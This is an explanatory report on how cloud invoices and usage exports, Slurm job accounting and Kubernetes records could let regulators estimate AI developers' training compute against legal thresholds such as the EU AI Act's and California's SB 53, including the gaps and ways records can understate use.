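# Cloud Bills, Cluster Job Records and Data-Center Monitoring as Evidence of AI Compute Use

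## What do regulators need to know about AI compute, and who already records it?

Compute is the amount of calculation a computer does. AI developers need a great deal of it, and several governments now use the amount that went into a model to decide which legal duties its developer has. To apply such a rule, a regulator has to find out how much the developer used.

Companies that run AI hardware already keep records of its use for their own purposes. Cloud companies send invoices. Schedulers, the programs that assign a cluster's machines to jobs (Slurm and Kubernetes are the best known), record who ran each job, on what hardware and for how long, which engineers call job accounting. Monitoring systems collect telemetry, meaning continuous measurements of chip activity, network traffic and power, so that staff can find faults. How much regulators could learn from these records without new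 hardware matters in practice for AI governance, because tamper-resistant meters inside the chips mostly do not exist.

### Chips, clusters and the companies that run them

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor designed for AI calculations. The main examples are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A node is a single computer in a data center, and it usually holds several AI chips. A cluster is a group of nodes connected by a network fast enough for them to work on one task together.

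AI chips are used mainly for training, in which a model learns from a large body of data, and inference, in which the finished model answers requests. The same chips can do either, so showing that they were busy doesn't prove that anyone was training a model.

Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each typically one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s is the rate at which a chip performs these operations. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip of 2024, has a peak rate of about 10^15 FLOP/s. At that rate, a single H100 would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 FLOP, so developers train large models on tens of thousands of chips at once. In practice, no workload reaches the peak rate. A workload's utilization is the share of the peak rate that it achieves.

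The operator is whoever runs a cluster and controls its record-keeping systems. An operator that supplies computing power to others, as Amazon Web Services does, is a compute provider, and a customer who rents from it is a tenant. One company can have several of these roles. Google rents out clusters and also trains its own models on clusters it runs. For that training, Google keeps the records and would also have to answer to a regulator.

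### Why laws count training compute

Lawmakers want to regulate the developers of the most capable models without burdening the rest of the industry. Capability is hard to measure, especially before a model exists, so training compute serves as a stand-in. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a paper by researchers from Oxford and several policy institutes, gives the usual argument that new capabilities, and the risks that come with them, are likely to appear first in models that took a lot of compute to train. Compute can also be counted, and very few firms can afford enough of it to cross a high threshold.

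Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its "cumulative" training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, current to 27 July 2026. It then counts as a model with systemic risk, and its developer has extra duties to assess and reduce that risk. A handful of companies were developing such models at the end of 2024, though this may change, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, and it can amend the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. Under Recital 111 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and risk. The European Commission's guidelines use a far lower figure, 10^23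 FLOP, as part of the test for whether a model is general-purpose at all.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one with broad training data, general outputs and many possible uses) whose training took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", ten times the European threshold for systemic risk. The heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, defines the term in almost the same words.

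The first version of New York's law also required that the compute for a model cost more than $100 million, but an amendment of March 2026 dropped that condition, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A cloud bill would have measured that part of the legal test directly, in dollars, but now somebody has to convert whatever the bill lists into operations.

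The thresholds apply to a model, not to a single job on a cluster. Both state laws add the compute used for fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset), reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications to that of the original run. A developer may carry out these stages months apart and on different clusters, so even a perfect record of the largest job can understate the legal total. Both laws also count integer operations, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by switching to integer arithmetic. The duties can begin before a model reaches the threshold, because a company that has started training and intends to pass 10^26 operations is already a frontier developer.

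Regulators now depend largely on developers for these totals. In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of expecting to meet it, and must supply its own estimate and the method behind it (PPC Land, *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*). The Commission has had some means of pressing for honest answers since 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to evaluate models, restrict them and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In California and New York, the transparency report that accompanies a new frontier model does not have to state the model's training compute. California's legislature anticipated the difficulty of relying on developers, and it required the state's Department of Technology to review the statute's definitions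 every year and consider whether "parties other than the frontier developer" can verify who falls under them (AGORA, 2025, *California SB 53*).

### Four things a regulator may want to establish

"How much compute did this company use?" covers several questions, and they need different evidence.

The easiest question to answer is how much capacity a firm can use: how many AI chips, of what type, with what network between them. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required firms to report clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second and had fast internal networks. At its peak rate, a cluster of that size would pass 10^26 operations in about twelve days. Heim and colleagues point out that such a high threshold would miss some clusters capable of training frontier models. A cluster a fifth as large would reach the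 same total in about two months at its peak rate. Capacity limits what a firm could have done in a given period, but it doesn't show what the firm did.

Consumption is a closer measure, and its natural unit is the chip-hour, which is one AI chip allocated to a user for one hour. A tenant who holds 10,000 chips for 30 days has consumed 7.2 million chip-hours, whether the chips were training a model or sat idle because of a software fault. Converting chip-hours into FLOP requires the chip's peak rate and an assumption about utilization.

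Regulators also need to know the size of individual training runs. Heim and colleagues describe the chips and time available to a customer as a "compute budget", which the customer can use for one large run, several small ones or serving a finished model to users. The total is the same in each case, so it gives only an upper bound on any single run, and often a loose one. To tighten that bound, a regulator needs to know which chips worked together and on what. To apply the legal thresholds, it must then add up the compute from all the runs that contributed to the same model.

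The hardest thing to establish is that no undeclared run took place. Suppose a developer's chips performed 3 × 10^26 FLOP over a year. The developer declares one model that took 8 × 10^25, below the American thresholds, and says that the rest went to experiments and inference. The regulator checks the declared run and finds the figure correct. That check doesn't cover the remaining 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is enough for a second model at more than twice the 10^26 threshold. To rule out a second model, the regulator has to know what the chips were doing for the rest of the year. Heim and colleagues coined the term compute accounting for estimates of how much compute a customer consumed. It can be extended to this problem by comparing the estimate with the declared uses to see how much compute is unexplained.

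Sometimes the upper bound is enough to rule out a large training run. A tenant that used 10^24 FLOP in total cannot have trained a 10^26 FLOP model on those chips, so no one needs to look at its jobs. This would clear nearly all of a cloud company's customers, but only for the chips in the record. A developer can divide a large workload among accounts or compute providers so that no single record crosses a threshold. This is called compute structuring, after the bank customers who split deposits to avoid reports. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers also estimate the rate at which a customer is using compute, since a customer who trains part of a model with each of several providers in turn may show a suspicious rate well before any one total looks suspicious. They also want providers to report in a standard form, so that someone can add up a customer's use across providers.

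### Compute providers as record keepers

The same paper makes the main proposal for using existing records. Heim and colleagues argue that compute providers should act as intermediaries between AI developers and governments, much as banks do in enforcing money-laundering rules. Providers would secure the infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers claim about their workloads and, in some cases, cut off customers who break the rules. Record keeping is the least demanding of these jobs, since providers would only collect and store selected data, without actively analyzing what customers do. They already hold much of this data for billing, maintenance and fraud detection.

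Under the proposal, a provider might give a regulator high-level usage figures on request and hold more detailed data in confidence until an investigation or a court calls for it. The proposal also describes uses beyond checking thresholds. Governments could follow trends in AI development, link large customers to real legal entities, and identify who built a system that had caused harm. The scheme covers only customers with enough compute for frontier models. Its definition of "compute provider" includes firms such as Meta that run clusters mainly for themselves, so that a developer could not avoid the scheme by calling its use internal.

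The paper sorts the available data into five kinds.

| Kind of data | Examples | Do providers already collect it? | What could a customer do to distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses | Yes | Give false details for much of it |
| Billing | Hardware requested, hours of use | Yes | Little or nothing |
| Cluster | Power consumption, network traffic between nodes | Yes | Modify the workload to disguise it, probably at a cost in performance |
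| Node | Activity of the chips' cores, use of memory bandwidth | Some do | Modify the workload, with the same likely cost |
| Workload | Code, training data, training settings | No; providers typically cannot inspect or keep it, by design | Does not arise while providers lack the data |

Every provider has billing data, and tenants can hardly change it. It is enough for a rough estimate of capacity and consumption. Cluster and node data could help identify training runs and refine estimates of their size. Only workload data, which providers do not hold, would show directly what a customer trained and on what material.

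The evidence behind the table is fairly thin. It comes from six interviews with large and small commercial compute providers between October 2023 and February 2024, public information, and the privacy policies of six companies: Amazon Web Services, CoreWeave, FluidStack, Google Cloud, Lambda Labs and Microsoft. A privacy policy states what a company may collect, but it is a poor guide to how finely the company measures or how long it keeps the measurements. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that no major provider publishes its exact procedures for allocating, measuring and invoicing use. This hardly matters for billing data, since a company that charges by the hour must count hours, but it matters more for the node data, where "some do" could describe anything from a common practice to a rare one.

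The authors think providers could probably recognize large-scale pre-training (the first and usually largest stage of training) and large-scale inference. They make no such claim for fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, but state laws in California and New York now count both toward the threshold of 10^26 operations.

The last column of the table also needs to be read with caution, because it concerns only customers. A provider can edit its own billing database, even though its tenants cannot. Where the compute provider and the developer are separate companies with separate interests, the provider's records are an independent check on the developer. That independence is weaker or absent where one company does both jobs or the two are close partners, and the authors observe that the most advanced AI research takes place at or with the largest cloud companies.

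### Meters on the chip, and three tests for any record

The main alternative is on-chip metering, which records use inside the AI chip itself in a form meant to resist alteration by the chip's owner. Today's chips already contain performance counters, which tally events such as executed instructions, but an operator reads these with ordinary software and can store, discard or change the results. A meter fit for regulation would have to protect its readings from the operator, for example by signing them with a cryptographic key that the operator cannot extract. The regulator would then not need to trust the operator as much. But such a meter needs suitable hardware, and even if manufacturers added one to every new chip, most chips in use would lack it for years.

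Three properties make it possible to compare an invoice, a job log, a power reading and an on-chip meter on equal terms.

A record is complete if it includes all the relevant use of the chips it is supposed to describe. A scheduler's log is incomplete if staff can start work on a machine without going through the scheduler. Gaps have little effect on an estimate of capacity, but they can invalidate a claim that nothing else ran on the chips.

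A record is falsifiable if its keeper can alter it undetected. This is a defect, unlike falsifiability in the philosophy of science, which is a virtue of theories. Whether a keeper can do this depends on who else holds evidence of the same events. For example, if an operator deletes a month of jobs from its own database, its electricity bill may still show power use that the remaining job records don't account for.

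Coverage is the share of all AI chips for which a given kind of record exists. A cloud company's invoices can be complete and accurate but still omit a cluster that a developer owns and runs itself, because nobody bills the developer for using it.

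## What does a cloud bill show about a customer's compute use?

Suppose a developer rents 256 machines, each with eight GPUs, from a cloud provider for 30 days. The provider's billing system keeps a detailed record of the rental so that it can charge the developer. This record is good evidence of how many chips the developer held and for how long, but much weaker evidence of what the developer did with them. Under some contracts, the bill doesn't even show the hours.

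### From a running machine to an invoice

When a tenant requests a type of machine in a particular region, the provider's control system finds free nodes, assigns them to the tenant's account and logs the start time. It logs the stop time when the tenant gives the machines back. Under ordinary hourly terms, the tenant pays for all the time in between, so an idle machine costs as much as a busy one. Heim and colleagues report that providers bill on-demand nodes in units of seconds to hours, and reserved nodes in units of days to months.

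The service that runs the machines then reports usage to the billing system, with some delay. Google's customers can typically see their costs within a day, according to Google Cloud's *Structure of Detailed data export*, the reference for its billing records. Microsoft's Azure cloud usually takes 8 to 24 hours, according to Microsoft's documentation for Azure in China. The billing system multiplies each quantity by a price, applies the discounts and credits in the customer's contract, and adds up the month's charges. Azure typically closes a billing period within three days of its end. Amazon Web Services (AWS) takes a little longer. Its usage lines have no invoice number until the report is final, generally after the 6th or 7th of the next month, according to AWS's *Column Definitions*.

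Even then, the figures can change. Usage that a Google service reports late may appear on the next month's invoice. If Google finds an error, it leaves the old invoice unchanged and adds rows that cancel the wrong charge and give the correct one, with the date of the original use. A regulator who copied January's records in early February could therefore miss later corrections. Google labels each correction, with a separate code for usage it measured wrongly, so a later copy shows both the original figure and the change.

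### The invoice and the usage data behind it

The invoice itself contains little of this detail. AWS's *Knowing the differences between Billing and Cost Explorer data* describes billing data, the basis of the invoice, as monthly and without detail on individual resources. Cost Explorer, AWS's cost-analysis tool, can show hourly use and individual machines. The invoice also lists charges when AWS makes them, which may be long before the customer uses the compute. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the 256 machines in the earlier example would cost about $35.9 million for a year and about $2.9 million for thirty days. If the developer committed to a full year in September and paid in advance, the September invoice would include the whole $35.9 million. Someone who had only that invoice and took it for one month's rental would overestimate the developer's use by a factor of twelve.

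A regulator needs the detailed usage export to count chip-hours. Each row of this table covers the use of one resource over a short period. In an hourly export, the example would fill at least 184,320 rows, one per machine per hour. The table below lists the relevant columns in the exports of three large cloud companies. The AWS columns come from AWS's *Line item details*, and the Azure columns come from Microsoft's column list for Azure in China. The last column of the table gives the equivalents in FOCUS, a common format for billing data, from the FinOps Foundation's *Columns*. A SKU is a seller's code for a product.

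| What a regulator needs | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure | FOCUS 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Usage account ID | Billing account ID, project ID | Billing account ID, subscription ID | Billing account ID (mandatory), sub-account ID |
| Resource | Resource ID (optional) | Resource name, global name | Resource ID | Resource ID |
| Machine type | Usage type | Machine specification, SKU description | Meter name, product name | SKU ID, SKU price details |
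| Region | Availability zone, usage type | Region, zone | Resource location | Region ID |
| Period | Start and end time | Start and end of an hourly window | Date | Charge period start and end (mandatory) |
| Quantity | Usage amount | Usage amount and unit | Quantity and unit of measure | Pricing quantity and unit (mandatory), consumed quantity and unit |
| Contract terms | Line item type | Credits, reservation labels | Pricing model, reservation ID | Pricing category, capacity reservation ID and status |

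The FOCUS columns not marked "mandatory" are conditional, so a provider must include them only in circumstances the specification sets out. AWS lets the customer choose whether to include resource IDs. Without these IDs, a regulator can still total the hours for an account but can't follow a particular machine through the month.

The FinOps Open Cost and Usage Specification (FOCUS) exists because providers name and arrange their columns differently, which is inconvenient for companies that buy from several of them. The FinOps Foundation, an industry body for people who manage technology spending, maintains it. According to APMdigest, over a dozen providers, including AWS, supported the format when version 1.3 came out. Microsoft's *Tutorial* and Google Cloud's *Structure of FOCUS data export* describe exports in the same format. Of the formats now in use, FOCUS is the closest to the standard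 form of reporting that Heim and colleagues want.

The FOCUS billing format was designed to track costs. None of the 78 columns in version 1.3 is specifically for the number of AI chips in a machine, although the column for SKU price details can hold this information. SiliconANGLE's *The next frontier for FOCUS* (2026) describes companies struggling to fit GPU clusters and token-priced AI services into billing formats that predate them.

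FOCUS 1.4, which the foundation ratified in June 2026, is more useful to an auditor. Alpay and Cowsert (2026) explain in *Introducing FOCUS 1.4* that finance departments previously could not always match invoice lines to usage records. The new version adds a dataset of invoice details that links the two through standard identifiers. It also expands the data on long-term commitments from 13 columns to 30, so a reader can see, for instance, whether a customer committed to an amount of use or an amount of spending. Providers will need time to adopt these changes.

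### How far back the records go

Azure keeps cost and usage data for at least seven years. Customers can see the last 13 months on its website and fetch older data with a program. AWS's Cost Explorer covers 14 months by default, and customers can extend the monthly totals to 38 months, according to AWS's *Multi-year data at monthly granularity*, written for the company's European Sovereign Cloud. AWS's *Configuring multi-year and granular data* gives a limit of 14 days for hourly figures and for daily figures on individual resources.

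An AWS customer can keep the details for longer by switching on the Cost and Usage Report, which builds up month by month in the customer's own storage. A reply in the AWS forum thread *How to fetch previous months Cur reports* suggests that support staff might be able to fill in earlier months. Google's detailed export also starts when the customer enables it, and reaches back to the start of the previous month at most. If the customer turns it off, the data for that period may be missing.

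These are the periods for which customers can retrieve data, and a provider may keep its own copy longer. That matters if a regulator asks in December about a model that a developer trained in March. If the developer never switched on the export, it may have nothing finer than monthly totals. The developer could also edit the files in its own storage, so a copy straight from the provider is better evidence, assuming the provider hasn't falsified it. Azure's usage data still include resources that the customer has since deleted, so shutting the machines down afterwards doesn't hide them.

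### What the example proves

The arithmetic is short:

256 machines × 8 GPUs × 24 hours × 30 days = 1,474,560 chip-hours

To calculate GPU-hours from an AWS billing export, a regulator would select the rows for the right account, machine type and dates, add up the usage amounts to get 184,320 machine-hours, and multiply by eight, the number of GPUs listed in the machine's specification. Google Cloud can bill a machine's processor cores, memory and GPUs on separate rows. Adding up all the rows would count the same hour several times, so the total should include only the GPU rows.

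The result is strong evidence that this account was allocated 2,048 GPUs of a known type for 30 days, which limits how much compute it could have used from them. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the US Department of Commerce, Heim and Egan (2023) suggested that the department collect totals by region every six months, which would cost providers little.

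Chip-hours don't show whether the GPUs were busy or what they were doing, and the export adds little information about either. If the developer's software had crashed on the third day, the rows for the remaining 27 days would look the same.

The times when machines ran can hint at what they were used for. If all 256 machines started in the same hour, in the same zone, and stopped together a month later, a single long training run is more plausible than if their number rose and fell with the working day. But a research group that kept a fixed pool of machines for small experiments could leave the same pattern. Azure's billing rows give only a date, so they can't show whether two machines that each ran for twelve hours on the same day ran at the same time. Billing data also omit the network's layout. Heim and colleagues point out that a regulator would need this to know whether two nodes could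 have worked on the same task. Providers do meter data entering and leaving a cluster, and sometimes charge for it. Heavy traffic to outside machines might mean that those machines took part in the run.

Customers can add their own information to billing data. If the customer turns the feature on, Google's managed version of Kubernetes can include each workload's name and type in the billing export. The type distinguishes a job that runs to completion from a service that runs continuously. The customer chooses the name, and a name like "test-7" doesn't show what the workload does.

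A cloud bill records hours by account, and one developer may have dozens of accounts. Billing exports help connect accounts within one provider, because they place each account or project under the parent that pays the bill, but they don't connect accounts across providers. Heim and Egan suggest that providers use private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two firms find the customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists. A provider would then learn that a customer near a reporting threshold was also a heavy user elsewhere.

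### How the contract changes the evidence

The example assumes on-demand rental, which leaves the clearest record because the charge depends directly on the hours rented. Large customers often buy compute in other ways.

With a reservation, the customer commits in advance and pays less, but the charge on each row of the bill no longer tracks machine use. AWS puts the recurring fee for a reserved machine on one row and lists its hours on others, at a rate of zero. Under its Savings Plans, in which the customer commits to a level of spending, the covered hours appear at the ordinary price and a separate row cancels that price. An analyst who adds up dollars to measure use can easily go wrong, but can still count the hours by selecting the right rows. AWS's own dashboards count three types of charge as running usage: on-demand use, use under a reservation and use under a Savings Plan.

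Google Cloud also marks capacity that a customer reserved but did not use. If 56 of the 256 machines had been unclaimed all month, the developer could not have trained anything on 322,560 of the 1,474,560 chip-hours it paid for. A machine's billing terms can also change within an hour. In one of Google's sample results, a single machine's use between one and two o'clock is split into 3,009 units on demand and 591 units from a reservation, which together make up the full hour.

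When a customer leases a whole cluster at a fixed monthly fee, the invoice may be a single line with no usage to count. The price doesn't depend on when individual machines start or stop, so the provider has no billing reason to record those times. A regulator can multiply the number of chips in the contract by the length of the lease. For the example this gives the same 1,474,560, but the figure now measures leased capacity. It includes time when machines had not yet arrived or were under repair, unless the provider gave a credit for that time. Long commitments are common among buyers of big clusters. CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPU clusters, stated in its 2025 prospectus that committed contracts brought in 96% of its revenue in 2024. Customers under such contracts generally pay whether they use the capacity or not.

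With a managed training service, the customer submits a training job, and the provider starts and stops the machines. The machine hours appear in a different part of the bill, so a regulator who searched only for ordinary rented machines might overlook them. A charge for a training service is, however, better evidence of purpose than a charge for an ordinary rented machine. Google notes that its AI platform, Vertex AI, can use a customer's reserved machines for such jobs, and its billing export records which reservation and project supplied them.

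Many companies don't rent chips but send requests to another company's trained model through an API, a connection between programs. They pay by the token, a unit of text roughly as long as a short word. Their bills list tokens, and converting those to chip-hours would require facts about the model and its hardware that the customer doesn't have. This matters little to a regulator interested in training, because the chips are running the seller's model, and Heim and colleagues leave such services outside their scheme. The next version of FOCUS, which its makers planned for December 2026 according to TechTarget, should track AI services more closely, but that would help companies with budgeting more than it would help regulators.

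Credits reduce what the customer pays without reducing what it uses. If the developer had paid for all 256 machines with promotional credits, its invoice might have been zero dollars, but the export would still have listed every hour. AWS and Google show credits separately from usage, and Azure's cost data leave them out. Lee (2026), in *What Regulators Should Do About The AI Industry's Hidden Financial Loop*, writes that Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI by 2025, and that a significant part of this was reportedly Azure credits, which OpenAI spent on training. A regulator who tracked only OpenAI's cash payments would have missed the compute bought with those credits.

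When a customer buys cloud services through a reseller, the provider may know only the reseller, which sets its own prices and sends its own bills. AWS (2026) describes arrangements in which an account sees rates that the paying account's owner has chosen, so dividing the account's costs by AWS's list price would give the wrong number of hours. A provider can design its billing export to identify the companies involved. Microsoft's export for sales through partners has columns for the reseller and the customer, and FOCUS 1.3 requires separate names for the company that hosts a service, the company that sells it and the company that issues the invoice.

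When a user buys compute through a reseller, the same chip-hours may appear in both the provider's bill to the reseller and the reseller's bill to the user. To prevent double counting when someone merges the datasets, FOCUS 1.4 assigns an effective cost of zero to charges from a company that did not originate the usage data. This rule applies to costs, so a regulator adding up hours would need a similar rule for quantities.

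### What outsiders have inferred from spending

Journalists and researchers almost never see usage exports, so they have relied on spending figures. In November 2025 the writer Ed Zitron published figures from documents that he said showed OpenAI's spending on Azure. According to the documents, OpenAI spent $8.67 billion on inference in the first nine months of 2025 and about $3.8 billion in all of 2024. A month earlier, Zitron had reported that Anthropic spent $2.66 billion on AWS between January and September 2025.

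Converting such a sum into chip-hours requires a price per chip-hour. At $2, OpenAI's $8.67 billion would buy 4.3 billion chip-hours, equivalent to about 660,000 chips running continuously for the nine months. At $4, it would buy half as many. Both prices are plausible for Nvidia's H100 in 2025, but OpenAI's actual rate is confidential, and a customer of its size surely doesn't pay the list price. The calculation also assumes that the whole bill was for chips of one type. This is a poor assumption for Anthropic, because it uses Amazon's Trainium chips as well as GPUs, and an AWS bill also covers storage and ordinary processors. The AWS figure also leaves out Anthropic's use of Google's cloud to run models.

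The OpenAI documents concerned inference. TechCrunch reported at the time, citing a person familiar with the matter, that OpenAI paid for inference largely in cash and for training mostly with Microsoft's credits. If so, outsiders could most easily see the spending on inference, which matters least for a training threshold.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with roughly $5 billion going to research and development and $2 billion to inference. It worked largely from press reports about OpenAI's finances. In a separate estimate, it found that the final training runs of OpenAI's released models made up a minority of the research and development compute. Most of the rest went to experiments and to runs that did not lead directly to a released model. So even an exact figure for research spending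 would be little help in estimating the size of any one run.

Epoch's $2 billion for inference is also hard to reconcile with the $3.8 billion in Zitron's documents, though both are careful attempts to establish the same company's spending in the same year. The difference may come from how inference is defined or how credits are treated. The figures differ by nearly a factor of two even before anyone chooses a price per chip-hour to convert spending into compute.

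Securities filings are more reliable, since companies face legal penalties for false statements in them, but their categories are designed for investors. CoreWeave's prospectus shows that Microsoft accounted for 62% of its revenue in 2024, or roughly $1.2 billion. That makes Microsoft a very large renter of GPUs, but the prospectus doesn't show whether it used them itself or passed them on to a customer. The Chinese developer Zhipu, which listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, reported research and development costs of about 2.2 billion yuan for 2024, roughly 70% of which went to computing services. That is a little over $200 million, or about 100 million chip-hours at $2 each. The $2 price is a guess, and Chinese companies rent a mixture of older Nvidia chips and domestic ones, so the true number could be much higher or lower.

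Lee proposes that the US Securities and Exchange Commission make cloud providers report how much of their revenue comes from companies in which they hold a financial stake. Microsoft, for example, does not report this figure for Azure. The disclosure would improve the dollar figures by helping to separate purchases funded by the seller from the rest. A regulator would still have to request usage records to find out how many chips those customers held, and when.

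## What do Slurm and Kubernetes record about jobs?

The cloud bill for 256 machines didn't show whether they worked together or which jobs ran on them. The cluster's scheduler is a better source, because it chooses the machines for each job. Slurm, which is common on research clusters and supercomputers, can keep a permanent record of every job. Kubernetes, which companies first adopted to run websites and other services, tracks the cluster's current state and keeps little history, so operators need other software to keep a lasting record.

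### How Slurm records a job

To train a model on 2,048 GPUs, an engineer might write a short script that starts the training program, then submit it to Slurm with a request for 256 nodes of eight GPUs each. Slurm's central program, the controller, puts the job in a queue. When enough nodes are free, it allocates them, records the start time and launches the script. It records the end time and outcome when the script finishes or crashes, or when someone cancels the job.

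The controller passes these details to a second program, the database daemon, which writes them to an ordinary MySQL or MariaDB database. *Accounting and Resource Limits*, part of the manual from Slurm's developer, SchedMD, explains that one daemon can serve several clusters. A regulator may therefore need to request only one database from a firm with four clusters. If the daemon stops responding, the controller queues the records and sends them later, but in a long outage the queue can fill up, and the controller then drops records.

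These records are optional, and Slurm stores none of them if an operator leaves the accounting settings blank. Another setting enforces limits on users without storing any job information, which SchedMD suggests for sites that "don't really care about utilization". Operators of large shared clusters usually care about utilization because they have to divide expensive machines among teams.

### From a job record to chip-hours

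SchedMD's manual for *sacct*, the command that retrieves Slurm job records, lists more than 100 fields. A regulator would need about ten of them. The values below are invented to match the training job above.

| Field | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| JobID | 48213 | The job's number |
| User | mlin | The person who ran it |
| Account | pretraining | The team or project it ran under |
| JobName | run-c2 | A label, usually the user's choice |
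| NodeList | gpu[001-256] | The machines allocated |
| AllocTRES | gres/gpu=2048,node=256 | The resources allocated, here 2,048 GPUs on 256 nodes |
| Start | 2026-03-01T00:00:00 | When the job began |
| End | 2026-03-31T00:00:00 | When it ended |
| State | COMPLETED | How it ended; other values include FAILED, CANCELLED and TIMEOUT |

The job held its GPUs for 30 days, or 720 hours:

2,048 GPUs × 720 hours = 1,474,560 chip-hours

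That total matches the cloud bill, as it should if one job held every machine all month. Unlike the bill, the record shows that a single job held all the machines at once. It also lists a user and a team, so an investigator knows whom to ask. The record doesn't identify the model. Slurm has a field for the full command that submitted the job, and can also store the script if the operator turns that on. A script often names the training program and its settings, but it may only call another file, which Slurm doesn't store.

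Real records need more care because the number of GPUs requested can differ from the number allocated. In *understanding sacct output of job data wrt GRES (and an anomaly)*, a support request to SchedMD, Wickham (2020) reproduced the record of a job that ran for 16 seconds on two nodes. The requested-resources field listed four GPUs, and the allocated-resources field listed eight. Eight GPUs for 16 seconds is 0.036 chip-hours, and an analyst who used the requested number would have counted half of that.

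Slurm's records may not include the number of GPUs. By default, Slurm tracks processors, memory and nodes, but the operator has to add GPUs to the list, according to SchedMD's *Trackable RESources (TRES)*. Ole (2021), in *sacct cannot print GPU usage information*, reports that Slurm displayed the GPU of a running job but that the database had no GPU information for finished jobs. A regulator can sometimes estimate the number of GPUs by multiplying the number of nodes by eight, provided the job had its nodes to itself.

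Restarts can cause a more serious error. When a node fails, Slurm can put the job back in the queue under the same job number and start it again. It stores a record for each attempt, but the retrieval command shows only the latest one unless the analyst asks for duplicates. If a job runs for 20 days, loses a node, restarts and runs for 10 more, the default output shows only 10 days, a third of the true use.

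Slurm's repair tool can also shorten a job's recorded run time. The database occasionally lists a job as running when it no longer exists on the cluster. An administrator can fix these orphaned records with one command. According to SchedMD, this sets the job's end time to the latest of a few earlier times, including its start time. The repaired job will then often appear to have lasted no time, even if it ran for a week.

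### Time that the jobs don't account for

A regulator looking for undeclared work needs a record of the whole cluster's time as well as the jobs. Slurm can report how this time divides into several categories, which SchedMD's *sreport* defines. Nodes are "allocated" while jobs or reservations hold them, "down" when they are broken or withdrawn from service, and "planned down" mainly during maintenance. Time is "planned" when nodes are free but waiting jobs cannot start, for example because the jobs need more nodes than are available. The remaining time is counted as idle.

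SchedMD's sample report covers one hour on a small cluster. It lists 770 processor-minutes as allocated, 120 as down, 239 as planned and 3,791 as idle. The total is 4,920, or 82 processors for 60 minutes. The operator can request the same report in GPU time.

On the 2,048-GPU cluster, the categories for 30 days should add up to 1,474,560 GPU-hours. If the report lists 1,300,000 as allocated and the developer has declared jobs totaling 900,000, the other 400,000 need explaining. Some of the difference may have an innocent explanation, because Slurm counts reserved nodes as allocated even when no jobs are running on them. It is also worth checking the total against purchase records. If an operator owns 3,000 GPUs but its report covers only 2,048, the other 952 are unaccounted for.

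Busy clusters show little unused time in these reports. In *Determining Cluster Usage Rate*, a thread on Slurm's user mailing list, someone posted the figures for a cluster called Niflheim on 13 May 2021. Jobs and reservations took 98.22% of processor time, and processors were down for 0.11%. The remaining 1.67% was reserved for waiting jobs, and none was idle.

### Optional GPU figures and deletion

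Once an operator sets Slurm to track GPUs, it is also configured to collect how much memory they use and how active they are. In an example from SchedMD's *Generic Resource (GRES) Scheduling*, a test program on two Nvidia A100 GPUs produces an average activity of 100 and a total of 200. Such figures could help distinguish a job that computed for a month from one that crashed on the third day but kept its GPUs. Slurm can collect them only if the node has the right Nvidia or AMD software, and it doesn't provide them for a GPU that the operator has split into smaller virtual ones.

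Slurm's GPU usage fields are also easy to misread. Robertson (2024) couldn't find their units in the manual, turned to the source code, and then asked the mailing list in *Tracking GPU utilization with sacct*. SchedMD describes the values as high-water marks, so a GPU that was busy for an hour and idle for a week could still be recorded as 100. The cluster-wide report prints zero for these fields even when the individual job records contain nonzero values. None of the fields measures utilization as a share of peak FLOP/s.

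Slurm keeps job records indefinitely unless the operator sets an age limit, such as 12 months, to stop the database from growing too large. By default, Slurm does not archive records before deleting them, according to SchedMD's *slurmdbd.conf* manual, so they are lost unless the operator has turned archiving on. Hourly, daily and monthly totals have a separate age limit. A regulator who arrives after the job records are deleted may therefore still find how much each account used, but not whether that use was one large job or a thousand small ones.

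### Why Kubernetes has no lasting ledger

In Kubernetes, programs run inside pods, and the scheduler assigns each pod to a node. For a task that should run to completion, the user creates a Job, which describes the task and the pods it needs. Kubernetes stores this description in its central database and keeps starting pods until the task is done.

A Kubernetes Job is a usable record while it exists. *Jobs*, a page of the Kubernetes manual, gives the example of a training task with eight pods and one GPU per pod. If the task ran for ten hours, it would use about 80 chip-hours. This estimate is rough because fewer pods than planned may be running at any moment and Kubernetes replaces failed pods. Pauses are a worse problem because Kubernetes resets a Job's start time when someone suspends and later resumes it. A Job that ran for 20 days before a pause and five days after it would appear to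 have run for only five days.

Kubernetes does not need finished Jobs for its own work, and the manual warns that keeping them puts pressure on the API server, the central program that handles requests from users and other programs. Its developers therefore added a feature that automatically deletes a finished Job after a period that the user or operator chooses. According to Kubernetes' *Automatic Cleanup for Finished Jobs*, the feature also deletes the Job's pods. Kubernetes' *KEP-592*, the feature's design proposal, lists several projects that needed it, including Kubeflow, a set of tools for machine learning.

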